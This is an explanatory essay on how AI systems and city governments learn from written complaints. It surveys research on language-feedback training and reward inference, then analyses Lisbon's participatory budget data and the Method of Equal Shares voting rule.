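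Their remedy is to estimate how well each hypothesis explains the person's behaviour. The robot assumes that the probability of a push is proportional to e^(−βC), where *C* is the push's cost under a given hypothesis. When β is zero, the model treats the push as random, and a larger β means that the person is following the hypothesis more closely. If β is low for every hypothesis, none of them explains the push well, so the robot learns little from it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier study of this idea, found that it significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant corrections and preserved performance when the corrections were relevant.

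This remedy would probably miss the city's error, because "ramps matter more" explains the woman's letter quite well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise in the input, especially if it has many hypotheses to choose from. It then needs much more input before no single hypothesis can explain all of it. A letter from the man with night blindness would help, since no hypothesis about ramps accounts for it. An official who reads the two letters together is more likely to notice confinement than one who closes each case separately.

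Some programs can add a factor when told about it. The agent in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) starts out unaware of things that matter to its decisions and learns new concepts from an expert's messages. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) identifies three types of advice that together guarantee optimal behaviour in the long run, whatever the agent knew at first. But the expert and the agent must share a formal language agreed in advance, while residents write in ordinary prose.

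A language model can avoid that difficulty by writing "days confined at home" into a new hypothesis as soon as it reads the letter. The city still has to work out how many such days each schedule would cause, which requires knowing who depends on which repair. Xu and colleagues assume this step is already done, since the agent in their theory knows what reward each hypothesis gives to each action. If those rewards can be wrong by up to δ, the bound on regret rises by about 2δ per round.

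### A text that is misread

The theory also requires a verifier that can tell which hypotheses a comment contradicts. A comment such as "This is a disgrace" rules out few hypotheses because it shows only that the writer is unhappy. Even when comments are clearer, the choice of verifier can greatly affect the results. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) describes TRACE, a program that learns a user's requirements from remarks such as "I wanted something from the 90s". In a film-recommendation test, the version of TRACE that searches without using the requirements users name found an acceptable recommendation in 57 percent of runs when fixed rules detected contradictions, but in 21 percent when a language model detected them.

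A system may also fail to use the feedback it receives. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models of that time, including Claude 3.7, did not fully incorporate external feedback, and that attempts to fix this helped only modestly. The study ruled out several explanations, including the models' confidence and the complexity of the reasoning, but did not find the cause. Newer models may do better.

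In Xu and colleagues' theory, verifier errors that average out do no lasting harm. But if the verifier consistently penalizes the true hypothesis by up to Δ more than the best-fitting one, the bound on regret grows each round by an amount on the order of √Δ. Even an error of 0.01 could then reduce the reward in every round by roughly a tenth of the maximum, and more letters would not reduce that loss.

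### A complainant who is wrong about the cause

Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits the comments at least as well on average as any other, though individual comments can be wrong. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) makes the same assumption in applying the transfer eluder dimension to a method for training language models.

Complaints may be systematically wrong about the cause of delays, because residents can see how long they wait but not why. Many will blame slow crews, since they have met the crews but have never heard of the scheduling program. If the city accepts this explanation, a hundred letters will make it more confident of the wrong cause.

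In the lock example, suppose a helper says the second dial is wrong when it is right. The searcher discards all 10,000 combinations with that digit, including the one that opens the lock, and can then try the other 90,000 without success. HELiX's tolerance protects it from an occasional error like this. But its set of hypotheses only shrinks, so if repeated errors eliminate the true hypothesis, later comments cannot restore it.

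Bad feedback can be worse than none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave AI agents accurate, misleading or no results from their tools. Persistently misleading results could leave an agent worse off than no results, though it partly recovered if accurate evidence arrived later. Honest mistakes are enough to cause this damage, even if nobody submits false complaints on purpose.

TRACE reduces the risk by testing each named requirement before adopting it. It generates several options that meet the requirement, shows them to the user, and adopts the requirement only if no reply contradicts it. When Li and colleagues replaced half the requirements extracted from users' remarks with false ones, TRACE still succeeded in 60 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for the best method that accepted each requirement immediately. With no replacements, the success rates were 90 and 23 percent.

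Users' reasons still saved a lot of searching when TRACE tested them first. In a code-breaking game with 60 candidate requirements, three of them true, TRACE tested an average of 18 candidates when the feedback named a violated requirement and 51 when it did not. It succeeded in 99 percent of runs with naming and 74 percent without. In theory, naming a violated requirement reduces the number of tests from the order of *H*, the number of candidates, to the order of *K*/*p*, where *K* is the number of true requirements and *p* is the chance of extracting a missing one from an informative reply.

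That result assumes that the true requirements are among the candidates and that every false candidate conflicts with what the user wants. A film cannot be from both the 1980s and the 1990s, so a user will soon object to the wrong decade. But a city can have both slow crews and a bad metric. If it hires faster crews, residents are unlikely to object, and the city may accept the woman's explanation without finding the main fault. It would do better to separate what she experienced, which she can describe reliably, from her theory of why it happened.

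### When a comparison is enough

Reading people's reasons is not always worth the effort. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, argues that two-way comparisons are enough to learn the general direction of people's preferences, but that more specific aims, such as finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning or stating a constraint, need richer feedback. The survey also analysed a dataset in which several people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers, scored how much better one was, and explained their judgments. A person's choice alone contained most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and the scores and explanations added only a little.

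The test's design favours comparisons, because they are used to predict another comparison. Residents' choices between the two repair plans would also score well on such a test, even if the majority chose the wrong plan.

Explanations were more informative about how strongly a person preferred an answer. They contained about 0.9 bits of information about this beyond which answer it was, and almost none once the researchers shuffled them between people. Some of this information may just repeat the score, since a comment that an answer is "slightly better" restates it in words. The difference between the comments on two answers also tended to point in the same direction as the difference between the answers, which suggests that comments can guide revision. The survey's conclusion that comments explain why people disagree has weaker support, because its test predicted disagreement from the chatbot's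 answers, not from the comments.

An operator can also combine comparisons with stated reasons. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a system, CUPID, that helps a user choose a language model by showing pairs of answers and asking which is better. The user may add a remark such as "I need a cheap model", and CUPID gives a bonus to models that fit. It caps the bonus relative to how far apart the models' scores already are, so that a remark influences the search without controlling it. A cap like this limits the harm from a mistaken remark. In the city, it would also limit the effect of the woman's letter, which is accurate but would be outweighed by nine out of ten comparisons.

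## How written feedback is used to change a model or its goal

An operator can use a comment it trusts to change how a model behaves or what goal the model pursues. Most research on this concerns chatbots, so suppose that a language model drafts the city's monthly repair schedule and has just proposed Plan A. The resident's feedback is, "I cannot leave home while the ramp is broken."

### Revising an answer and training on the revision

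*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method called imitation learning from language feedback. A person reads a model's summary of an online post and describes its most important shortcoming. A language model then uses this comment to write five revisions and, in a separate query, picks the one that best incorporates the comment. Finally, the developer fine-tunes a model, adjusting its internal parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the chosen revision when it sees only the post.

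If *x* is the post and *y′* is the chosen revision, the training maximizes log p(*y′* | *x*). The comment does not appear in this expression because it affects training only through *y′*. In the city, the model would redraft Plan A as something like Plan B, and training would make such plans more likely next month, but nobody could tell from the trained model that a woman had been stuck at home.

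After training on 5,000 revisions, the model wrote summaries that judges preferred to human-written ones 31.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.5 percent for the model that had written the first drafts. Scheurer and colleagues got better results than with comments alone by training a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries and using it to pick the best of 64 candidates. When they used it to choose among the comment-trained model's summaries, the win rate reached 50.8 percent, about level with human writers, so the two kinds of feedback evidently contained different information.

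The comments also explain only part of the overall improvement. Judges preferred the chosen revisions to the first drafts 69.1 percent of the time, but they preferred revisions written without any comment to the first drafts 59.4 percent of the time. About half of the margin above 50 percent therefore came from asking the model to try again. The chosen revisions addressed the comment's main point in 57.4 percent of cases, compared with 30.8 percent for revisions written without the comment.

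### When a fixed reward judges the revision

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. A model that also gets a critique can often do better on its second attempt. But this doesn't necessarily improve its future first attempts, and the first attempt is usually the only one a user wants to see. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed two ways to use critiques to improve first attempts too.

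Their first algorithm, self distillation, has the model answer a question *x*, read a critique and write a second answer *y₁*. Training then adjusts the probability of giving *y₁* in response to the question alone, in proportion to

A = R(*x*, *y₁*) − the average reward of the first answers.

The update follows A × ∇ log π(*y₁* | *x*), where π is the model's probability of writing an answer and ∇ log π(*y₁* | *x*) is the direction to move its parameters to raise the probability of *y₁*, the second answer. The model becomes more likely to give the second answer on its first try when A is positive, and less likely when A is negative.

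Suppose one of four first answers is right, and after the critiques all four second answers are right. Each second answer then has an advantage of 0.75 over the first answers' average score of 0.25. A more common method would compare the second answers with their own average, which gives an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the critiques even though every second answer was right.

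The second algorithm, feedback modeling, trains the model to predict the critique. It adds a penalty of −log p(*c* | *x*, *y*) to the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, where *c* is the critique of answer *y*. The model can then criticize its own drafts when no critic is available.

Song and colleagues tested both algorithms on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and used a much larger language model to write the critiques. The baseline was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

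| First-attempt accuracy | Reward only (GRPO) | Self distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains were large on the puzzles and small in mathematics. The content of the critiques mattered, because self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

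However, the reward R stays fixed. If the city's reward is the negative of the average wait, Plan A's reward is −4.8 and Plan B's is −5.5. Suppose the model's first drafts are all Plan A and the resident's sentence prompts it to write Plan B. The advantage of Plan B is then −5.5 + 4.8 = −0.7, so training makes Plan B less likely, even though it is the better plan. With feedback modeling, the model might also learn to predict complaints from ramp users and still draft Plan A.

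### Training without a reward

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a feedback-conditional policy, which avoids this conflict because its training objective has no reward. The developer collects questions, answers and comments on the answers, then places each comment before its question and trains the model to produce the answer that drew the comment. Training maximizes log π(*o* | *x*, *c*), the log-probability of the answer *o* given the question *x* and the comment *c*. The model can learn from bad answers as well as good ones because it only has to learn which answers attract which comments. A user can then put a favourable comment before a new question to request an answer that would deserve it.

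With enough data, the probability of an answer under a given comment is proportional to

π_ref(*o* | *x*) × p(*c* | *x*, *o*),

which is how likely the original model was to write the answer, multiplied by how likely the answer is to draw the comment. Suppose the city's model originally drafts Plan A nine times in ten and Plan B once in ten. If a tenth of the comments on Plan A and nine-tenths of those on Plan B say that the ramps were mended in good time, the products are 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9. An official who requests a plan that would draw this comment now gets Plan B half the time. A second stage of training can raise this further. The model writes answers under favourable comments, receives fresh comments on what it wrote, and trains on those.

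On five mathematics tests, the method averaged 38.7 percent after both stages, compared with 38.4 percent for GRPO and 27.0 percent for the untrained model. On general reasoning tests it scored 47.8 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for the best method based on scores. Training on comments therefore worked about as well as training on scores here, a weaker result than for the logic puzzles. To prepare the data, Luo and colleagues still used correctness to select a right and a wrong answer to each question, and numerical scores to assemble a pool of favourable comments. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote all the comments. When it imitated ordinary users instead of professional reviewers, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points.

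The model learned to respond to the content of a comment. When given a wholly favourable comment, it solved 68.5 percent of the problems in one mathematics test, compared with 17.1 percent when given a wholly unfavourable one. An official could therefore try asking for a plan that "leaves nobody stuck at home", even if no designer had listed confinement as a problem. This would work only if the model had learned from its training comments which plans draw that remark.

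Training on favourable comments can also run into Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. When the pool of comments included praise for concise answers, the model's answers got shorter and shorter and training became unstable. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which short answers earned more praise for brevity. After they filtered out such comments, answers grew steadily longer.

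### Learning from the next message

People often object to a chatbot's answer in their next message without filling in any feedback form. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turned these messages into training data. Their method runs the same model twice over an answer it has already given, once as before and once with the user's next message in view, and compares the probability of each word. (Strictly, it compares tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.) The advantage of word *i* is

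Aᵢ = log [ π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ],

where *x* is the conversation so far, *y*₍<ᵢ₎ the answer up to that word, and *o* now stands for the user's next message. Training makes words with positive advantages more likely and words with negative ones less likely. This amounts to training the model to answer as it would have if it had known what the user was about to write.

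In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model says yes but adds a clause repeating the point, and the user complains. When the model is given the complaint, it assigns the extra words lower probability. If the probability of one of those words fell from 0.5 to 0.05, its advantage would be log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. A single rating would have applied to the whole answer, including the correct "yes".

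Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, which gave about 50,000 answers with a next message. For Qwen3-8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and accuracy on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0 percent. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. These results compare each model with itself before training, so they do not establish an advantage over ratings.

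The 14,000 conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping roughly 3 percent of the original collection. After training on a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.4 points and its score on hard prompts fell slightly.

This method has no fixed reward that would exclude an unlisted factor. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, under idealized assumptions, it implicitly maximizes whatever the user values. But the user may be a city official, and then the woman with the broken ramp doesn't write the next message, which the method learns from. A user who rejects a true correction may also train the model to agree with falsehoods, since the method cannot distinguish benign from adversarial messages. Someone who gives up and changes the subject has little effect, because the advantages are close to zero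 or occasionally slightly positive.

This training changes the model's parameters but doesn't keep the reason in a readable form, and the same is true when a developer trains on revisions. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) describes a variant that also maintains written hypotheses about the user's preferences. The model receives these hypotheses both when it can see the next message and when it can't. People can read and correct a written hypothesis such as "prefers short answers."

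### Turning a comment into a reward

Other researchers use comments to infer the reward. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) models the reward as a weighted sum of listed features, R = *w* · φ, where φ records which features are present and *w* describes how much the person likes or dislikes each one. A program reduces a comment to a sentiment score ζ and a set of target features *f*, then adjusts *w* so that *f* · *w* comes close to ζ.

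How the program identifies a comment's target features depends on the kind of comment. "Good job" refers to everything the learner has just done, "top left would have been better" refers to whatever was in the top left, and "yellow is bad" names a feature directly. In the researchers' game, where a robot collected coloured shapes of unknown value, one teacher wrote that light-blue squares were "high valued", and the program scored the sentiment at +13. The estimate for blue squares starts at 0 with a variance of 25, and the program treats a comment as an observation with a variance of 0.5. The new estimate is therefore 13 × 25 / 25.5, or about 12.7, so a single comment moves the estimate almost all the way to the sentiment score.

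With live human teachers, the best version of the method averaged 42.8 percent of the highest possible score. Human learners, who also saw their scores, averaged 44.3 percent. In a separate test, the same version reached 58.2 percent when it learned only from descriptive comments and 50.4 percent when it learned only from praise and criticism, the feedback in the experiment most like a rating.

Its success depended partly on assuming that features a comment doesn't mention matter less, so after each comment it lowered the weights of all of them. That assumption makes sense for a teacher who can see every object and picks out the important ones, but it would be dangerous in the city. The woman wrote about her ramp because it was the broken thing she knew about, so her silence about street lamps isn't evidence that they matter less.

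Her sentence shows how changing a goal differs from changing behaviour. Suppose the program has separate weights for ordinary waiting days and ramp waiting days, and her sentence raises the ramp weight from 1 to 1.5. This is above the break-even point of 1.35, so the program chooses Plan B. A model trained on a revised draft would make the same choice. Now suppose next month has 990 ordinary repairs and 10 broken ramps, with each plan's waits per repair unchanged. Plan A totals 1,980 + 450 = 2,430 weighted waiting days, and Plan B totals 4,950 + 150 = 5,100. The reweighted program switches back to Plan A, but the model may keep producing Plan B because it learned from an example of a good plan, not from a statement of what made it good.

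The city would also have to decide whether she meant her sentence as a request about one ramp or a claim about all of them. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models this as a choice between instructions about what to do and descriptions of what is valuable. If a listener will make *H* decisions, a helpful speaker gives the present decision a weight of 1/*H* and the future ones together a weight of 1 − 1/*H*. Instructions are best when *H* is 1, and descriptions are best when the listener must act alone for longer.

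In an experiment, 99 people advising imaginary tourists on picking mushrooms tended to give instructions to tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions to those who would visit several. A program that inferred from each message how far ahead the speaker was thinking learned more than one that took the messages literally. By this reasoning, the instruction "send a crew to my ramp" should change one job, while the description "being shut in is worse than most delays" should change the metric.

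Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, did not use a list of features. In their main experiment, an agent had to find a hidden ten-step path across a grid marked with landmarks such as a clock. Twenty-six people watched its attempts and wrote comments. A language model converted each comment into labels for particular squares, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and the agent used the labels to plan its next attempt. Each square began with an expected reward of 0.5, and one good label raised it to 0.75. If somebody wrote "go above the clock", the agent kept only the label for the square above the clock.

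After four comments, 25.5 percent of the agents followed the path exactly. None did so when people compared pairs of attempts instead, or when the program reduced each comment to a single sentiment score. No agent succeeded with free comments until the researchers told people what the agent could understand. Before that, people wrote things like "follow the gray path", which was useless because the agent could not see the path it was trying to find. The city could have the same problem if residents referred to things missing from its records.

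In another test, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues wanted a program to make an orange X on one face of a Rubik's Cube. A program with the correct reward, which increased with each orange square on the diagonals, got stuck with three of the five squares right. Ten comments were enough to produce the whole pattern, because people could see where the program was stuck and tell it which square to change. Comments can therefore help even when the reward measures the right thing but is a poor guide for learning.

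### Adding a factor that nobody listed

Most methods for changing a reward can only use factors already described to the program. The features in both studies by Sumers and colleagues came from fixed lists. *Masked IRL* (2025) has a language model read an instruction to a robot and select which features matter, but the model chooses from only five, including the robot's distance from a table and the angle of a mug. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' method can reward any state, but the state must record whatever made it good or bad. If the city's state is a list of open repairs and their ages, the method can label a long-broken ramp as bad but cannot represent that someone is unable to leave home.

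An operator can get around this by writing the goal in words. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns experts' comments on documents into a rubric, a written list of criteria. A language model drafts the rubric from past comments and uses it to predict what the experts wrote about particular passages. Another language model grades the predictions, and the method then revises the rubric. It can add criteria for concerns the experts raised that the rubric lacks, split criteria that are too broad, and merge duplicates.

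Each criterion states when it applies, what the concern is, and where its boundaries lie, and gives some examples. In the city, a criterion could apply whenever a person depends on the broken item to leave home. It would then cover the man with night blindness, who gets no help from a higher weight on ramps. Officials could read the criterion and argue about its boundaries.

Yoshida and colleagues graded the predicted comments from 0 to 10. Across nine tasks, the average grade rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.93 with the refined one. The improvement was much smaller on the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The largest improvement was in cybersecurity, from 1.18 to 7.43. The researchers had generated those comments from an existing rubric, which presumably made it easier to recover a rubric from them.

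*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also lets the list of goals grow. Its shopping agent might begin with "buy cake ingredients" and add "no dairy" once the user mentions it. A language model proposes sets of goals, compares them in pairs to judge which fits the conversation better, and discards the unlikely ones. The agent then acts on the sets that win enough of these comparisons. With this method, "nobody should be stuck at home" could enter the city's goals on the day the letter arrived. But the reward is the number of current goals that a result satisfies, so the new goal would count exactly as much as "finish the street lamps quickly", and the value of *w* would remain undecided.

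People's behaviour can also reveal missing factors. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a system in which a language model proposes features that the current reward lacks. The system then learns a new reward and checks whether it explains what people demonstrated. This could help the city if it had records of how a good dispatcher handled urgent cases, though a complaint would reach the system only indirectly.

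A reward model can also learn to give reasons without anyone writing down a list of goals. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains reward models to write critiques that resemble human ones. This is meant to stop a model from choosing the right answer for the wrong reason, such as correctly preferring Plan B but only because it mistakes Plan B for the cheaper plan. But human critiques are expensive, and the method's measure of resemblance is only about 86 percent accurate, which makes training less stable.

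*EnGRICH* (2026) measures how much of a person's reasoning such a model recovers. A language model breaks the person's feedback into separate points and matches them with the claims in the model's critique. The score is 2*M* / (*a* + *h*), where *M* is the total strength of the matches, *a* the number of claims and *h* the number of points the person made. If the person made four points and the critique makes six claims, three of which match fully, the score is 6/10. A critique that listed every possible point would score poorly because each extra claim increases *a*.

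Grouping close variants together gives eleven methods, which differ in whether they could take in a factor such as confinement.

| What the method can do with an unlisted factor | Methods |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the reward is fixed (1) | Reinforcement learning from text feedback |
| Adjust the goal only through features or states already recorded (3) | Weights from sentiment; selection from a feature list; labels on states |
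| Absorb the factor into a model's parameters without listing it (4) | Training on revisions; feedback-conditional training; learning from next messages; reward models trained on critiques |
| Add the factor to the goal by name (3) | Rubrics from comments; growing lists of goals; features proposed to explain demonstrations |

So seven of the eleven could respond to a factor that the designer never listed, but only three would record it where an official could find it. The benchmark results are weak evidence of this ability. For example, a model that learns to take into account something a mathematics test leaves out won't score higher on the test as a result. The largest gains over numerical rewards, on the logic puzzles, also came from the one method that cannot change its goal.

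## Complaints compared with votes in participatory budgeting

The benchmarks for these methods measure how well a model learns from existing comments. They can't show whether people complain about the same things they vote for. Some cities have records of both, because their residents vote on how to spend part of the budget and also bring complaints to the council.

### How a participatory budget works

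In participatory budgeting, residents decide how a city spends a fixed sum. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) describes the steps that most versions share. Residents propose projects, and officials remove those that are infeasible or break the rules. Each remaining project gets a cost estimate, residents vote on the shortlist, and a rule turns the ballots into a set of winners that fits the budget. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out.

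Porto Alegre's residents influenced spending on sewers, schools and health care. McDonough (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting in Europe*, found that the more modest European versions generally pay for one-off extras. South Dublin sets aside €300,000, or 1 percent of the local area's annual budget, for projects that must be new and ineligible for existing council funding. Residents have submitted 1,125 ideas, of which 126 reached the ballot and 62 won.

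In participatory budgeting, the vote count serves as a metric, because the city funds the projects with the most votes and treats the result as what residents want. The process is not a deployed optimizer, though, since people make most of the decisions.

### Lisbon's complaints and Lisbon's winners

In 2008, Lisbon became the first European capital to adopt participatory budgeting for a whole city, and it allotted about €2.5 million a year to the program between 2014 and 2017. In the master's dissertation *Lisbon Participatory Budgeting Success*, Silva (2023) compared the projects from those years with complaints that residents made at council meetings held around the city. The complaints produced 1,508 entries when sorted by topic, with a complaint about two topics counted twice. There were 61 winning projects.

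| Topic | Complaints | Proposals | Projects on the ballot | Winning projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public space and urban regeneration | 25% | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| Roads and transport | 22% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| Urban hygiene | 12% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Green space, environment and energy | 6% | 19% | 33% | 25% |
| Sport | 2% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| Culture | 1% | 7% | 7% | 16% |

Urban hygiene, which includes street cleaning and rubbish collection, drew 183 complaints and won one project, while culture drew 19 complaints and won ten projects. These counts alone are not enough to conclude that the vote overlooked a serious problem revealed by the complaints.

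But most of the gap arose before anyone voted. Hygiene made up only 3 percent of the ballot, and its projects won about as often as green ones did (one of 18, compared with 15 of 232). One winner is too few to establish much, and the hygiene projects did get fewer votes on average, about 95 each compared with 286. Still, voters would have had to choose seven of the 18 hygiene projects for hygiene to make up 12 percent of the wins. Screening by officials doesn't explain the gap either, since they accepted 59 percent of hygiene proposals and only 39 percent of cultural ones. It remains unclear why people proposed so few hygiene projects when they complained about hygiene so often.

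Silva matched the topics of complaints to the topics of projects by hand, which might explain the contrasts between them. Some matches are debatable, such as putting complaints about noise under social rights and complaints about tourism under security and civil protection. But hygiene and culture had the same names in both sets of records, so the largest contrasts hardly depend on these choices. Even so, a resident might complain about a dirty park under hygiene and propose to improve it under green space. The proposal figures are also rough because 29 percent of proposals had no topic, but almost every project on the ballot had a topic, and hygiene's share of those projects was just as low.

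The people who complained may also have been different from those who proposed projects or voted, but Silva did not know who had complained. The typical proposer in 2017 was a man aged 30 to 49 with a university degree, who may have lived on cleaner streets than the people who went to the meetings. According to the Centre for Public Impact, an organisation that studies government, nearly a quarter of Lisbon's votes come from people who work in the city or visit it but live elsewhere. These voters have less reason to care about rubbish on a residential street, but their votes can't explain the gap because it already existed when voting began.

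The best explanation is probably that a project budget can't pay for most of what people complained about. Câmara Municipal de Lisboa's *Proposta n.º 122/2025* (2025), the city council's draft rules for the 2025/26 edition, limits a project to €125,000 and 18 months. It excludes work already in the city's annual plan and projects whose running costs are out of proportion to their benefits. If similar rules applied in 2014, a resident could have proposed new bins but not more frequent collection, which would explain why the gap appeared at the proposal stage. The explanation also fits culture, because a concert is easy to fund as a one-off and few people go to a council meeting to complain about a lack of concerts. The same person could therefore consistently complain about rubbish and vote for a concert.

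The Lisbon figures therefore aren't evidence that voters chose badly, but a council that relied on its participatory budget to learn what bothered residents would have heard very little about a topic that made up an eighth of the complaints.

### The 54 percent figure

Silva's tables don't show that participatory budgeting resolved complaints in most of Lisbon, although the abstract reports positive outcomes in 54 percent of the city's 24 parishes. For each topic in each parish, Silva divided the number of winning projects by the number of complaints, then averaged the results across topics. The 54 percent appears to be the 13 parishes that scored at least 5 percent. Seven parishes scored zero, and the dissertation's conclusion reports significant results in only 11.

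Even the best scores mean little. Beato tied for first with 17 percent because it scored 100 percent for culture, 50 percent for housing and zero for the seven other topics its residents had complained about. If only one person in a parish complained about culture, a single cultural project is enough to score 100 percent on that topic, even if the project is unrelated to the complaint. A parish's score could also double if its residents made half as many complaints. Every parish scored zero for urban hygiene.

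Silva also trained a program to predict which projects would win and found that the number of complaints in a parish was one of the useful inputs. The program was right 96 percent of the time, but only 12 of the 104 projects in the test had won, so always predicting defeat would have been right 88 percent of the time. Another input was the number of votes each project received, which largely decides the winners. The result is therefore very weak evidence that complaints influenced what the city funded.

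### A week to object

Lisbon also accepts complaints about the participatory budget itself. In the early years, officials filtered and merged proposals on their own, and the Centre for Public Impact reports that residents saw this as discretionary and complained widely. The city began to consult people before merging their proposals and opened a period for complaints when it published the provisional list of projects. The 2011/12 rules of the Câmara Municipal de Lisboa let residents object by email from July 18 to July 22 if officials had rejected a proposal or turned it into a project the residents disagreed with.

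According to a report by Câmara Municipal de Lisboa, residents made 539 proposals in the 2018/19 edition of the city's participatory budget. Officials eventually accepted 143 of them, which they combined into 122 projects. During the complaint period, from February 11 to 18, 2019, the city received 43 complaints, of which 36 concerned rejected proposals, five concerned the descriptions of projects, and two were general. Officials reviewed them over the next eight days and replied to all of them. As a result, four more proposals went onto the ballot.

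Four is a small number compared with roughly 400 rejections, but only 36 complaints contested a rejection. Other rejections may have gone uncontested because people accepted the city's reasons or missed the week for complaints.

The procedure suits reasoned objections because officials have to give their reasons first. They rejected most proposals for conflicting with the city's plans or duplicating work already in them. If the city tells a woman that it rejected her proposal because the work is already planned, she can look at the plan and reply that her street isn't in it. An official can then check whether she is right. If she replies instead that the rules should let residents fund street cleaning, the official may agree but still has to reject the proposal. This is single-loop learning in Argyris's sense, because the review can correct how officials apply the rules but doesn't change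 the rules themselves. The earlier complaints about merging went further and changed the procedure.

### A complaint that the ballots can prove

Researchers in social choice, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a decision, have defined a complaint that a group can prove from the ballots alone. Suppose a city has 1,000 voters, 600 in the north and 400 in the south, and a budget of 100,000. Each area has ten proposed projects, and each project costs 10,000. Voters approve every project in their own area and none in the other. If the city funds the projects with the most votes, it funds all ten in the north and none in the south.

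The southern voters can object that they are 40 percent of the electorate, that 40 percent of the budget would pay for four projects they all approve, and that none of these was funded. Anyone with the ballots and the list of costs can check these claims. The objection also includes the value judgment that every voter is entitled to an equal share of the money. A defender of the simple count could reply that its ten projects collect 6,000 approvals in total, while six northern and four southern projects would collect 5,200.

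Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, turn the southern voters' objection into a general test called extended justified representation. Let *S* be a group of voters and *T* a set of projects. The group has a claim if

|S| / n ≥ cost(T) / B

and every member approves every project in *T*, where *n* is the number of voters and *B* is the budget. A voting rule passes the test if, for every such group, at least one member approves at least |T| of the projects that the rule funds. In the example, *S* is the 400 southern voters and *T* is any four southern projects. At least one southern voter must therefore approve four funded projects, and because these voters all approve the same projects, the city has to fund four of them.

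No rule can always protect every member of a group, so protecting only one is less odd than it may seem. Suppose there are eight voters and enough money for three of four equally expensive projects. Four voters each approve a single project, each a different one. The other four approve two projects each: A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and A. Every project then has three supporters, who are entitled to three-eighths of the money, which is more than a project costs. Each project also has one supporter who approves nothing else, so the city would have to fund all four to give every member of every group a project.

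Many cities try to prevent the southern voters' problem by dividing the money between districts in advance. In 2018/19, Lisbon reserved €300,000 for each of five zones and €1 million for larger or citywide projects. Peters and colleagues point out that this doesn't help groups who are scattered across a city, such as cyclists or parents who want a large playground. Wheelchair users are also spread thinly across districts and aren't a majority in any of them.

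### The Method of Equal Shares

The Method of Equal Shares, which Peters and colleagues called Rule X, passes the test without any districts. It divides the budget equally among the voters, so each of the 1,000 voters in the example gets 100. A project can win only if the people who approve it have enough money left to pay for it. They split the cost evenly, except that anyone who can't afford an equal part pays whatever they have left. The method repeatedly funds the project with the lowest price per supporter and stops when no remaining project's supporters can afford it.

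To find that price, let bᵢ be the money voter *i* has left, and let uᵢ(c) be 1 if the voter approves project *c* and 0 otherwise. The price ρ is the number that satisfies

Σᵢ min(bᵢ, ρ × uᵢ(c)) = cost(c).

A northern project costs each of its 600 supporters 16.67, and a southern one costs each of its 400 supporters 25, so the method funds northern projects first. After six of them, the northern voters have each spent their 100, and the method then funds four southern projects.

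The southern voters would still be protected if they also approved some projects elsewhere. The method always buys the project with the lowest cost per supporter, so as long as they all have at least 25 left and one of their shared projects is still available, it will not charge any of them more than 25 for a different project. So none of them can run out of money before the method has funded at least four projects they approved. Peters and colleagues' proof extends this reasoning to projects with different costs, where some older proportional rules fail.

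The Polish towns of Wieliczka and Świecie and the Swiss town of Aarau have used the method in real votes. In Aarau it funded 17 of 33 projects, while a simple vote count would have funded seven. But it left out the third most popular project, and that project's voters may well have felt they had a justified complaint too.
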